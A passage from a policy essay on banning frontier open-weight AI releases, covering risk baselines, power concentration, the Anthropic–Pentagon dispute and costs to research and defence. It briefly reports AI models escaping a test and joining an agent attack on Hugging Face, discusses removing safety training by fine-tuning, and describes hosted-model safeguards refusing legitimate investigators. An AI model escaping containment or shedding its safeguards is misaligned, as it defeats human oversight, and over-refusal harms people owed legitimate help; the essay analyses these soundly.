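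Suppose each new open model raises the risk of some attack by 3 percent over the level left by the previous one. After ten releases the risk is about 34 percent higher than at the start (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), and after 24 it has doubled. A rule that blocked only releases adding more than 5 percent would have allowed all of them.

Trials would not detect the individual steps. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without the new model, as in Hong's internet group, a 3 percent relative increase would raise that figure to 6.8 percent. A trial would need roughly 250,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Researchers who tested ten such steps in a row would correctly report no significant effect each time.

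Supporters of open release, including Tse and colleagues, have also raised this problem. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level without any clear jump.

The 3 percent figure is invented, and the real pattern will be less regular. Many releases add almost no risk because they are no more capable than models people can already download. Defences may improve in the meantime, and total risk could even fall. The example also assumes that capability always leads to attacks, which also require motive and materials.

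Still, as the objection shows, developers and legislators face different decisions. Once an equally dangerous model is public, one company adds little safety by withholding its own. A legislator is choosing a rule for the whole series, and should compare a future in which all these models are released with one in which they are not. Judging each release against the last also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. If Kimi K3 had been dangerous, Beam could have been just as dangerous without adding any marginal risk. The NTIA recognized this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. However, its own third condition counts only what future releases add to those already out.

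### What a fixed baseline would cost

One remedy is to choose a date and compare every later model with what was available then. No one seems to have proposed this in detail. Suppose a law allows the risk to rise 25 percent above its level on 1 January 2025, and each release raises the risk by 3 percent. After seven releases the total increase would be 23 percent, and the law would block the eighth because it would bring the total to 27 percent.

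The rule would sometimes block models for no benefit. If a foreign company published the eighth model anyway, releasing a domestic model of the same ability would still be illegal, even though anyone could download the foreign one. Companies that released early would also have used up the allowance, so later companies could not release their models.

The baseline would be hard to preserve. A regulator can store old open weights, but it would need to secure copies of closed models because companies regularly retire them. It also can't preserve the internet as it was in 2025, or the way people used it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, but four of the 76 people still reported using AI occasionally. In a few years, researchers may struggle to find volunteers whose habits and skills AI has not changed.

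A fixed date also does not account for improvements in defence. If every company that sells synthetic DNA starts checking its orders, a model with the same knowledge becomes less dangerous. The law would have to allow for that, and each adjustment would be an opportunity to relax the limit for other reasons. People would also dispute the choice of date, because a later date exempts everything released before it.

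It might be better to compare a model both with what is public today and with what was public at a fixed date. The first comparison shows whether blocking the model would achieve anything, and the second shows how much the total risk has changed since that date. A fixed limit on a model's worst-case score largely serves the second purpose, because the limit does not rise when a rival publishes something dangerous. It also means the regulator does not have to reconstruct what was public at the earlier date.

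### Can the test measure a slow loss of influence?

All these methods assume that attacks can be counted. Gradual disempowerment does not involve countable attacks, so the six-step test is hard to apply to it from the start.

Naming the threat means identifying an attacker and their resources. The ministry example may involve a senior official with bad intentions, but Kulveit and co-authors attribute most of the damage to ordinary people making reasonable requests. Estimating the existing risk means knowing how much influence people have already lost, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Lobbyists, large companies and unaccountable officials weakened public control long before AI, and closed models may be adding to the problem now.

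The existing defences against gradual disempowerment are elections, courts, a free press and civil servants who refuse improper orders. Gradual disempowerment is largely a process in which these defences weaken, so an assessment that assumes they will hold leaves out much of the danger. In most misuse cases, an analyst can treat the defences as separate from the threat, since writing a scam, for example, does not make a spam filter worse.

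The fourth step, evidence of added risk, is more promising than it looks. Today's closed models are a poor baseline because no law yet requires them to have protective dispositions, but Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines. The relevant one is a world in which closed models have these dispositions and people can remove them from open models.

Suppose the managers of 1,000 public offices each give 100 improper orders a year. A model with its safety training intact carries out 10 of them, and an open model with that training removed carries out 90. If every office uses the protected model, 10,000 improper orders succeed. If 50 offices switch to the open model, the total rises to 14,000, and if 500 switch, it reaches 50,000. Researchers could measure the two compliance rates in a laboratory, but no test of a model can show how many offices would switch, which matters at least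 as much. Offices where improper orders are common would also have the most reason to switch, so the last two totals may be too low.

Even a good count of improper orders would leave out the reasonable delegations that make up most of the process, as well as any influence that open models give to people who would otherwise depend on a few companies. Open release could weaken or strengthen collective control overall, whereas there is rarely doubt about the direction of its effect on the risk from pathogens.

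### Two readings of the missing evidence

Evidence on this kind of harm is generally scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it particularly sparse for risks that arise when AI systems interact with social and institutional systems. The report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting early, which may produce a useless law, and waiting for more evidence, which may allow serious harm.

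One could read the gap as a reason for caution. The harm would build up in small steps, like the 3 percent additions, but there would not even be a success rate to measure. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear proof could be a serious mistake. The same argument applies here and may be stronger, because people who have lost influence over their institutions will find it harder to demand a correction.

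The lack of a baseline can also be a reason not to legislate. Without one, a government could not tell how much protection the ban provided or when it was no longer needed, so the law would be hard to improve or repeal. The precautionary argument would also justify banning many other technologies that might slowly change who holds power, including closed AI. And because it is uncertain whether open release makes the harm more or less likely, a ban could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

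The second reading seems stronger when applied to a ban today. An obedient model matters less to collective control once it is out of date, so a government that waits a few years for evidence probably loses less than it would with pathogens. But waiting is defensible only if someone is collecting the evidence, and the NTIA's experience suggests that monitoring can stop while the promise to monitor still stands.

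A government could start by requiring its own offices to record which models they use, whether anyone has altered the safety training, and which decisions officials have delegated to the models. These records would show how often offices switch to models whose safety training has been removed, which is the number missing from the calculation above, though they would not measure influence directly. Offices would need to start keeping them soon, because once most have delegated their work, it will be too late to record a baseline for comparison.

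## Would a ban protect collective control or concentrate power?

A ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models would leave those weights only with the companies that train them, and governments can give those companies orders. That is an awkward result for a law meant to keep people in control of their institutions. Protective dispositions are supposed to stop a small group from using obedient AI in place of other people's cooperation. A ban would shrink the group that holds the best AI without itself making that group trustworthy.

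### The objection from concentration

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter, argues that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It asks policymakers to keep the frontier "plural" by avoiding early restrictions on open models. Tse and colleagues make the more political argument that open release gives people outside the leading laboratories real influence over how AI is developed, tested and governed.

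The market is already concentrated. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88 percent of the AI that American companies use in production through APIs. The article's author works for Reflection, the company behind Beam. A count of API use also probably misses much of what companies run on their own machines. Publishing weights is legal in this market, so open release has evidently not been enough to prevent concentration.

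A ban could still make the concentration harder to undo. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) predicts that it would give a few American companies a competitive advantage protected by law and encourage them to capture their regulators. The companies would have a financial reason to oppose lifting the ban, even after someone had built safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes a more direct danger, which it calls exclusive access. If only a head of state or the leaders of one company can use the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design, everyone else may have nothing comparable to resist them with. Forethought recommends sharing these capabilities among several independent bodies, which would give far fewer people access than publishing weights.

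Developers could still sell their services under a ban, so a ban alone would not make access exclusive. But customers would have access only as long as the developer and its government permitted it. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to let the US government approve every customer for its newest model. Developers of closed services also choose which version to sell, and their leaders can keep a stronger or more obedient one for themselves.

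### Dependence on foreign providers

Outside the United States and China, the objection is partly about hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that rent out computing power. Thirty of those countries offered GPUs, the chips that AI mostly runs on. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries cannot train a leading model. But they can download and adapt a version of somebody else's model that is small enough for ordinary servers.

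Gomes expects that if rich countries restrict such models and offer nothing in their place, people will use AI through unsupervised informal channels, governments will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western rules. He doubts that cheaper computing will close the divide by itself, because prices have fallen mainly for running finished models, while the computing power for advanced training keeps concentrating. He adds that a country renting a cheap foreign model still cannot align it to its own institutions.

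His argument is weaker against a ban with a capability threshold than against a general one, because the small models that run on ordinary servers would mostly remain legal at first. But small models are improving quickly, partly through distillation, and would eventually cross a fixed threshold.

Dependence matters for collective control because the people concerned are citizens of particular countries. A Brazilian ministry that rents an American model relies on an American company to keep the model loyal to Brazilian institutions, and on the American government not to interfere. Rich countries face the same problem. The British government is assessing what losing access to American models would cost it, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

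### Developers can retrain their own models

Keeping a model's weights private stops outsiders from removing its safety training, but the developer still can. The developer has the weights, the staff and the original training data, and fine-tuning costs it no more than it costs anyone else. A government that can command the developer can also have the safety training removed.

An American dispute in early 2026 came close to this. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon forbade some uses of its model Claude, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national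 defence. A senior official told Axios that the aim would be to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

Lawfare distinguished between the government demanding the existing model without the contractual limits and ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. Whether the Act covers a product that a company does not yet make is disputed. Anthropic refused. ASIS International quotes Amodei as saying that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a security risk while treating its model as essential to national security.

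Opponents of a ban can cite this dispute as evidence that closed weights offer little protection, because officials needed to pressure only one company. Supporters can reply that closed weights at least forced officials to ask the company. Had Claude's weights been public, the Pentagon could have fine-tuned a copy itself, without a contract or a public quarrel. Closed weights give the developer a veto over changes to the model, which has some value but depends on a few executives who may resist less next time or may want the changes themselves.

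Retraining a closed model is also easy to hide. A ministry that uses a model through an API cannot easily tell whether the model has changed since it was tested, and a developer could serve an altered version to one favoured customer. If the ministry could download the model, it could at least keep the file unchanged.

A ban on open release would not cover some of the worst cases, because developers would never intend to publish those models. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and security ministry. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, objects that Anthropic sells to the American government and military, so Anthropic's real concern is capability in the wrong state's hands. The objection has some force here, because any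 government can use an obedient model against its own citizens.

A ban protects collective control only if those who hold closed weights are bound by rules and outsiders can check that they comply. The law requiring protective dispositions would have to apply to the developers themselves, including to anything they build for the state.

### Many owners can erode control as well

Publishing weights would not necessarily keep power with the public. The pressures that Kulveit and co-authors describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) do not depend on how many people own the AI. A company that replaces its staff with AI gains an advantage over one that does not, whether three firms supply the AI or three thousand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same pressure and adds that people might become completely reliant on AI even if somebody provided for the unemployed.

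Kulveit and co-authors also expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which will make further replacement easier. States may gain unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise against these changes. Having many model owners would not obviously interrupt this process, because most would be companies and public bodies, and an employee does not gain influence when her employer owns its model instead of renting it.

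This is a good reply to the claim that diffusion is enough, but a weaker argument for a ban, which would limit who may own the strongest models without changing how many organisations compete to use them. Three closed providers could sell to every bank, ministry and newspaper, and each customer would still have the same reason to replace its staff. A ban would slow that replacement only if the closed models' dispositions restrained it, which is unproven, and a provider whose model refused tasks too often would lose customers to the other two.

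Open weights might even concentrate power in the end. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that free models discourage investment in better ones, and that the state will end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Stout disagrees, and points to Linux, a free operating system that private companies support and build on. Linux is a good sign that companies would build applications on free models, but weaker evidence that they would fund training, since somebody has to pay for each new frontier model. If a government usually paid, people would have many copies of a model whose dispositions a state had chosen.

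### Amodei's "false choice"

In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be in the hands of a few companies and politicians through regulation or be spread as widely as possible. He argued that good institutions can take power away from individuals, much as formal courts defend vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also said that rules can favour small companies, citing California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below $500 million.

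He also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because models tend to improve as developers put more computing power into them, a pattern known as scaling laws. He thought open weights help somewhat but mainly shift power to whoever has the most chips. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) also reports that he would prefer rules that reduce the risks of AI, constrain the leading companies and leave room for open models.

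The point about chips is sound. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. If a government and a newspaper download the same model, the government can run a million copies and the newspaper perhaps a few. But a newspaper investigating a ministry does not need a million copies. For people who want to hold those in power to account, access to one good model that nobody can switch off may matter more than matching their computing power.

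David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise. He expects any licensing agency to create queues and hold the United States back. Kahn disagrees, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. That is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation produces monopolies, but restaurants can open once they pass inspection, whereas a ban on publication removes one way of competing altogether. Exempting small companies would not help one whose open model was above the threshold.

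Amodei's argument therefore gives a ban little support, although it also undermines the usual case against one. It makes the case for or against a ban depend on the quality of the institutions. The court analogy has a weakness that matters for gradual disempowerment, since courts protect the vulnerable only while they are independent of the powerful. If AI gradually made judges and regulators dependent on the companies they supervise, or on a government that no longer needed voters' support, the institutions enforcing a ban would lose their independence too.

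### Comparing the two paths

Supporters of a ban usually compare a few holders who keep their models' safety training intact with many who have removed it. A fair comparison also includes the case where those few holders remove the safety training themselves.

| Path | Who loses influence | How fast | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few holders, dispositions intact | Anyone the holders decline to serve, and perhaps workers and citizens generally if the dispositions do too little | Slowly | Probably, while courts and legislatures can still bind the holders |
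| Many holders, dispositions removed | Workers and citizens who deal with the organisations that switch | Over years, one organisation at a time | Nobody can recall the weights, but an organisation can change the model it uses |
| A few holders, dispositions removed | Nearly everyone outside the group | Possibly within one software update | Technically easy, if anyone can still compel the holders |

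With many holders, the change may be slow enough for people to notice and resist, but slowness doesn't guarantee that they will. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises the process that Kulveit and co-authors describe as an effectively irreversible drift. An office could change its model on any day, but may never do so if its competitors have not. With a few holders, restoring the disposition takes another training run, but the people able to order that run may be the ones who had the disposition removed.

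An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. In the same 1,000 public offices as before, each manager gives 100 improper orders a year. A protected model carries out 10 of each manager's orders, and a model without its safety training carries out 90. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the closed providers all remove the dispositions from their models, either under government pressure or for their own purposes.

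With a ban, the expected number of improper orders carried out is 18,000. If 50 offices would switch to altered open models without a ban, the expected number rises to 21,600, because the other 950 offices still use closed models that the providers might alter. On these figures, the ban is better. Open release does not remove the risk that providers will retrain their models, though opponents of a ban sometimes write as if it did.

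But a ban may raise that risk. If customers have no comparable open model, controlling the closed providers gives a government or a company's leaders much more power, so they have more reason to try. Once the chance of retraining under a ban passes 14.5 percent, the ban becomes the worse option, and at 20 percent the expected number of improper orders is 26,000. If 500 offices would otherwise switch, the ban remains better until the chance reaches 55 percent. Nobody knows the chance of retraining or how many offices would switch.

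The averages also don't show how many of the abuses serve the same group. Fifty offices with altered models might serve fifty different managers, whose schemes would often conflict. If a few providers alter every office's model, 90,000 improper orders may go through in a year, and many of them could serve one group. Scattered abuses can do great damage, but they are less likely to put one faction in charge of the state. A cautious legislator might therefore reject a ban that looked slightly better on average. But open models also help a would-be dictator, because a leader with public weights doesn't need any company's consent to build a loyal civil service.

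### Conditions for a ban that serves its purpose

A ban would have a reasonable claim to protect collective control if the following conditions held.

1. The duty to keep protective dispositions covers every version of a model, including those the developer uses itself and those it supplies to armies and intelligence services.
2. Independent auditors can examine the weights and confirm that customers are using the version they examined.
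3. Neither a chief executive nor a minister can have a disposition removed alone. A court or legislature must agree, and the public must learn of it.
4. Several companies under separate control hold leading models, so that one decision cannot alter all of them.
5. Anyone who meets published terms can use the models, including opposition parties, journalists and foreign governments, and a provider needs a reason that a court can review before cutting anyone off.
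6. The ban ends for a model once its dispositions prove durable, or once it is too far behind to compete for serious work.

The first condition would meet the most political resistance. Kahn mentions that the United States could exempt national security models from safety rules, but thinks this would probably be a bad idea. Such an exemption would undo most of the condition's benefit for collective control, because soldiers and intelligence officers are among the people whose refusal has stopped past rulers. A government could reasonably want a military model that does not refuse lawful orders to fight. The law would then have to distinguish fighting a foreign enemy from acting against the country's own institutions, and that distinction would have to hold even when the model's use is classified or the government invokes emergency powers.

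Auditing is more practical, and a ban would make it easier because inspectors can visit a few companies with large data centres but can't inspect every computer that might run an open model. An auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with a fingerprint of the weights running on the servers. Gomes proposes making open models safer with chips that record and confirm what they run. The same technology could show whether a closed provider had carried out an undeclared training run. Auditors would also have to check the instructions and filters around the model, since a provider can use them to change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing the weights.

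Guaranteed access would address part of the objection about dependence. Gomes expects a restriction to drive fewer people to unsupervised channels if governments pair it with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. However, monitoring is a problem for opposition parties and journalists, because the provider can read their requests and a government may demand the records. The law would need to limit monitoring to serious misuse and keep the logs from the executive. Foreign governments would need a treaty, because Congress can change any guarantee made in American law.

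The Manhattan Institute has proposed trading antitrust relief for scheduled open releases, which suggests a way to meet the last condition. It notes that the leading American laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A ban could require them to publish each model once it had fallen below the threshold or far enough behind the frontier, after an independent check for dangers that do not fade with age, such as help with pathogens. Without this requirement, a temporary restriction might become permanent because no company would have a reason to end it.

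Some of the conditions conflict. Having more holders makes capture harder, but it also means more companies to audit and more competition to sell the most compliant model. The holders don't have to provide all the protection. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal argues that whoever builds an AI product decides what the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. A ministry that kept those permissions under the legislature's control would be safer with either kind of model. The Drupal founder would block a release only if it made a catastrophe much easier and blocking it meaningfully reduced the danger. He defines a catastrophe as mass casualties or something comparable, so a gradual loss of control might not qualify. His second requirement is still sensible for any ban.

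A legislature can ban publication in a day, but auditors, expert courts and access guarantees take years to establish. If the ban comes first, closed developers will have those years to become indispensable to the government that is supposed to check them. It would be safer to impose these checks on closed developers first, which would be worth doing even if the law never restricted open release.

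## What would a ban cost in innovation, research and defence?

Even with good auditors and guaranteed access to closed models, a ban on releasing the strongest open models would leave startups with fewer cheap models to build on, prevent researchers from looking inside the newest models, and deprive security teams of a tool that no provider can refuse them. The size of these losses depends mostly on where the threshold is set. The loudest complaints from businesses have been about a different law.

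### What businesses fear losing

In July 2026, when Washington seemed ready to cut off Chinese open models, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter of protest. They said that losing these models would "function as a tax on intelligence", and cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator makes money when startups do well. A partner in a venture capital firm that invests in technology and AI mentioned the letter in a commentary for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes one founder's prediction that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies.

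Investors have different financial interests in open models. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, so many funds would lose money if open models took those companies' customers.

The survey is weak evidence about the effects of a capability threshold. It covers one investor's network, and the headline figure does not show how many founders used models near the frontier or how hard switching would be for them. The founders also feared losing models they already had, but a ban on publishing new weights would leave those models on their servers. The harm would grow gradually as the models became outdated.

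The industry letter Microsoft published two days later claims that open weights create rivalry among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers as well as model developers. It also says open weights let an organisation use small, efficient models for everyday work and save the most capable ones for "genuine frontier problems". This is a good argument against a low threshold, but it partly supports a high one. If most everyday tasks don't need a frontier model, a ban that covers only frontier models would preserve most of the savings.

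Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that closed providers will build only a limited number of harnesses, the software that fits a model to a particular job, as Claude Code fits Anthropic's Claude to programming. Anyone can build and sell a harness for an open model. Open models can also run inside a car or a rescue drone, where a delay of a few tens of milliseconds may matter and the network connection may fail.

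Outside companies already build products on closed models through APIs, and under a ban they could still do so with models above the threshold. They would lose the freedom to change the model itself, run it offline and keep it after the provider retires it. Models small enough to run on a drone are unlikely to exceed a high threshold soon, so a ban would probably not cover them at first.

### What open models save

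The best estimate of the savings that is independent of the model developers comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Frank Nagle is, however, also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software and signed the industry letter. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. Open models scored about 90 percent as well as closed ones on standard tests, yet closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens.

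Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on the tests. They calculated what these customers would have saved by switching and scaled the result up to the whole market. Their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion for 2025, about 70 percent of total spending.

This figure does not measure the cost of a ban, because customers were legally free to switch in 2025 and most did not. The economists' reverse calculation comes closer. They estimated that users of open models across the whole market would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if they had needed to buy the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality. Even this estimate assumes that every open model disappears, while a threshold would remove only the most capable new ones.

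The $24.8 billion may also overestimate the possible savings. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, points out that it leaves out the cost of switching, which can be large for a company that has built its systems around one model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that open models may be cheap partly because others paid some of their development costs. If their developers distilled closed models, the closed companies paid for much of the underlying work, and Chinese developers may also receive state subsidies.

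The lower range is probably too low for 2026. Open models made up about 33 percent of OpenRouter's usage by late 2025, according to a report cited by the American Action Forum, a policy institute. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories accounted for only 23 percent of its traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, so the change elsewhere may be smaller, but open models are clearly saving customers more money than before.

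The reverse calculation also assumes that the prices of closed models stay fixed, but open models may keep those prices down. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a credible open release can limit what a closed provider charges even if nobody switches, because customers can threaten to leave. A ban would weaken that threat for the most capable models, since older open models are poor substitutes for them. Nobody seems to have measured how far prices would rise.

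A developer could offer its model through several cloud companies without publishing the weights, but this might not bring the same competition as open release. Nagle and Yue found up to 19 companies hosting the same open model and competing on price. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

The release of Kimi K3 showed that a model can be cheap without being open. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 at about a third of the price of leading American models, but planned to publish the weights only on 27 July. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) reports that demand rose so quickly that Moonshot had to stop accepting new customers. Until the weights were out, no other company could offer K3 to the customers Moonshot turned away.

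Open release may also improve later models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs a developer. In their account, developers accept the shortfall because they learn from the people who adapt their models, which helps them build a better next generation and attract more users. A ban could interrupt this learning for models above the threshold. The estimates are preliminary and come from an economic model of developers' choices, so they are better evidence of what would make openness worthwhile than of how much developers have learned.

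Larger figures are less useful for estimating the cost of a ban. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but most of that software would remain legal under any ban on model weights. They also acknowledge that studies of advanced open-weight models are scarce.

### Research that needs the weights

Some safety researchers work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Tse and colleagues note that some of this work requires direct access to the model's weights, which an ordinary API does not provide. They also value open weights because outsiders can check a developer's claims, attack a model with the tools real attackers would use, and repeat one another's experiments. They concede that weights alone are not enough to repeat the original training, which would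 also require the data and the code. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open models.

Structured access for vetted researchers could replace some of this. A provider could build an interface that shows a model's internal computations, or let researchers work with the weights in a secure laboratory. The table sets out how far such arrangements could go if providers cooperated.

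| Research | What it requires | Could structured access provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing answers and refusals | Many requests to a version that does not change | Yes |
| Interpretability | Reading and altering internal computations | Yes, with a special interface or a secure laboratory |
| Testing whether dispositions survive fine-tuning | Freedom to train the model towards bad behaviour | Mostly, if the provider permits hostile training |
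| Outside audit | Proof that customers use the version under test | Yes, and auditors could also inspect the provider's filters |
| Replication years later | A lasting copy of the same weights | Only if an independent body stores them |
| Building a new model from the old one | A copy the researcher controls | No |

Qi and colleagues did some of this work on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But the company under study controls this access. It may reject a proposal, take months to approve one, or see an embarrassing result before anyone publishes it. A law could forbid companies to suppress findings and have an independent body decide who gets access. Getting access would still take longer than downloading a model, and an unknown student with a good idea would have trouble getting it.

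*Openness Made All of This Possible*, by the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, adds that government evaluators and security researchers can examine public weights. This access matters most for models whose developers would not cooperate with auditors.

Restricting research would be a particular problem for a ban that is supposed to end once protective dispositions survive fine-tuning, because the only way to find out whether they do is for many people to try to remove them. The weaknesses of TAR, the tamper-resistance method, appeared only when others tested it. If only a few approved teams could attack the strongest models, a disposition might look durable because few people had tried to break it.

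A ban with a high threshold would not affect most of the early work. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments used small models, and researchers could test a disposition to protect elected officials on models of similar size. They would need special access only to confirm that the method also works in the largest models.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. A malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and the agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped from a test and were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

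The investigation is now the standard example of how open weights help defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attackers had touched. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Brookings names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

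The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually take, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can block defenders while an attacker continues, but it is weaker evidence against a ban. GLM-5.2 was already public, and a ban would have kept it from the investigators only if the threshold had been set below its level. The case also does not show how well the hosted models would have done without their safeguards, because nobody compared the models on the same log. Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, yet it wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

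Providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But those teams would still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company, and a small business that had never applied might not get approval in time if an attack began on a weekend. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security staff, recommends testing hosted models on real attack material beforehand and keeping a local model ready.

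People who investigate abuses of power could run into the same refusals. Suppose an auditor wants to know how an official kept contested decisions away from a minister, and gives a model the official's instructions and draft procedures. A model trained to refuse to help sideline elected officials might reject the auditor's request as well as the official's. An open model without that training would help both of them. Providers would therefore have to train protective dispositions that distinguish investigating a scheme from carrying it out, and mistakes in that training would do more harm under a ban.

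### When attack is faster than defence

The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defence. His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic-scale weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid vaccines. Amodei's company sells closed models, but he treats this as a question to test before release and does not claim to have settled it.

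The argument has two parts that need different evidence. The first is that a model would make an attack quick. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what current models can do. A new trial should give people without specialist training a current open model that researchers have trained to be as dangerous as possible, and test how far the participants get with harmless substitutes for a real pathogen. The second part is that defence would remain slow. Governments could test this with timed drills that cover detecting an outbreak, designing a vaccine, and making and distributing enough doses. If AI shortened only the design stage, Amodei's point would still hold, because making and distributing the doses would still take time.

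Another reason to think open weights matter less to defence in biology than in computing is that laboratories and companies that a government can identify do most of the work of making vaccines. Vetted access could therefore serve them fairly well. In computing, almost anyone who runs a server has to defend it, and no vetting scheme is likely to reach them all.

Software defenders can also move faster. The model that finds a flaw may help write the repair, and a company can release it the same day, but a hospital may take months to install it. It would be useful to compare, after each major open release, how soon attackers exploit newly found flaws and how soon most affected organisations fix them. The two weeks between GLM-5.3's launch and the publication of its weights offer a small opportunity to check whether early access led to more repairs. Experimenters could also give attacking and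 defending teams the same open model, then repeat the exercise with defenders limited to hosted models. If the defenders did much worse without a local model, a ban on models of that strength would do real harm to defence.

For collective control, the attackers are people inside institutions and the defenders are auditors, courts, journalists and opposition parties. A similar experiment could use a mock ministry, where some participants would use an altered open model to try to push improper decisions through and others would use hosted or open models to try to detect those decisions from the records. This would show which side gains more from open access in a short exercise, but not whether real auditors would still have the budget and legal powers to act after years in which the ministry needed fewer people.

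### How the threshold changes the cost

Who bears the losses described so far would depend on the ban's rules. A high threshold that covered a handful of models a year would mainly affect researchers who study frontier models, defenders who face the most capable attackers, and customers who benefit from price competition among the most capable models. Few startups could run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, because it has 2.8 trillion weights, but they would lose access to it through hosting companies, which could no longer offer it.

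A low threshold would affect the hospital that adapts a model to write notes, the university working on a minority language, and the founders in Y Combinator's survey. It would also require many more developers to pay for worst-case testing. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem.

Because training keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold that looked harmless when it became law could affect popular models within a few years. People want recent models, and Özcan and colleagues found that half of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

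An uncertain threshold may do more harm than a strict one, because it discourages lawful releases. Suppose a company expects to gain $20 million from publishing a model, but its lawyers see a 10 percent chance that a regulator will later rule that the model was above the threshold and impose a $300 million penalty. The expected penalty is $30 million, so the company keeps the weights private even though releasing them would probably have been legal. It would publish only if the chance of a penalty fell below about 6.7 percent. A nonprofit or university that earns nothing from a release would tolerate even less risk.

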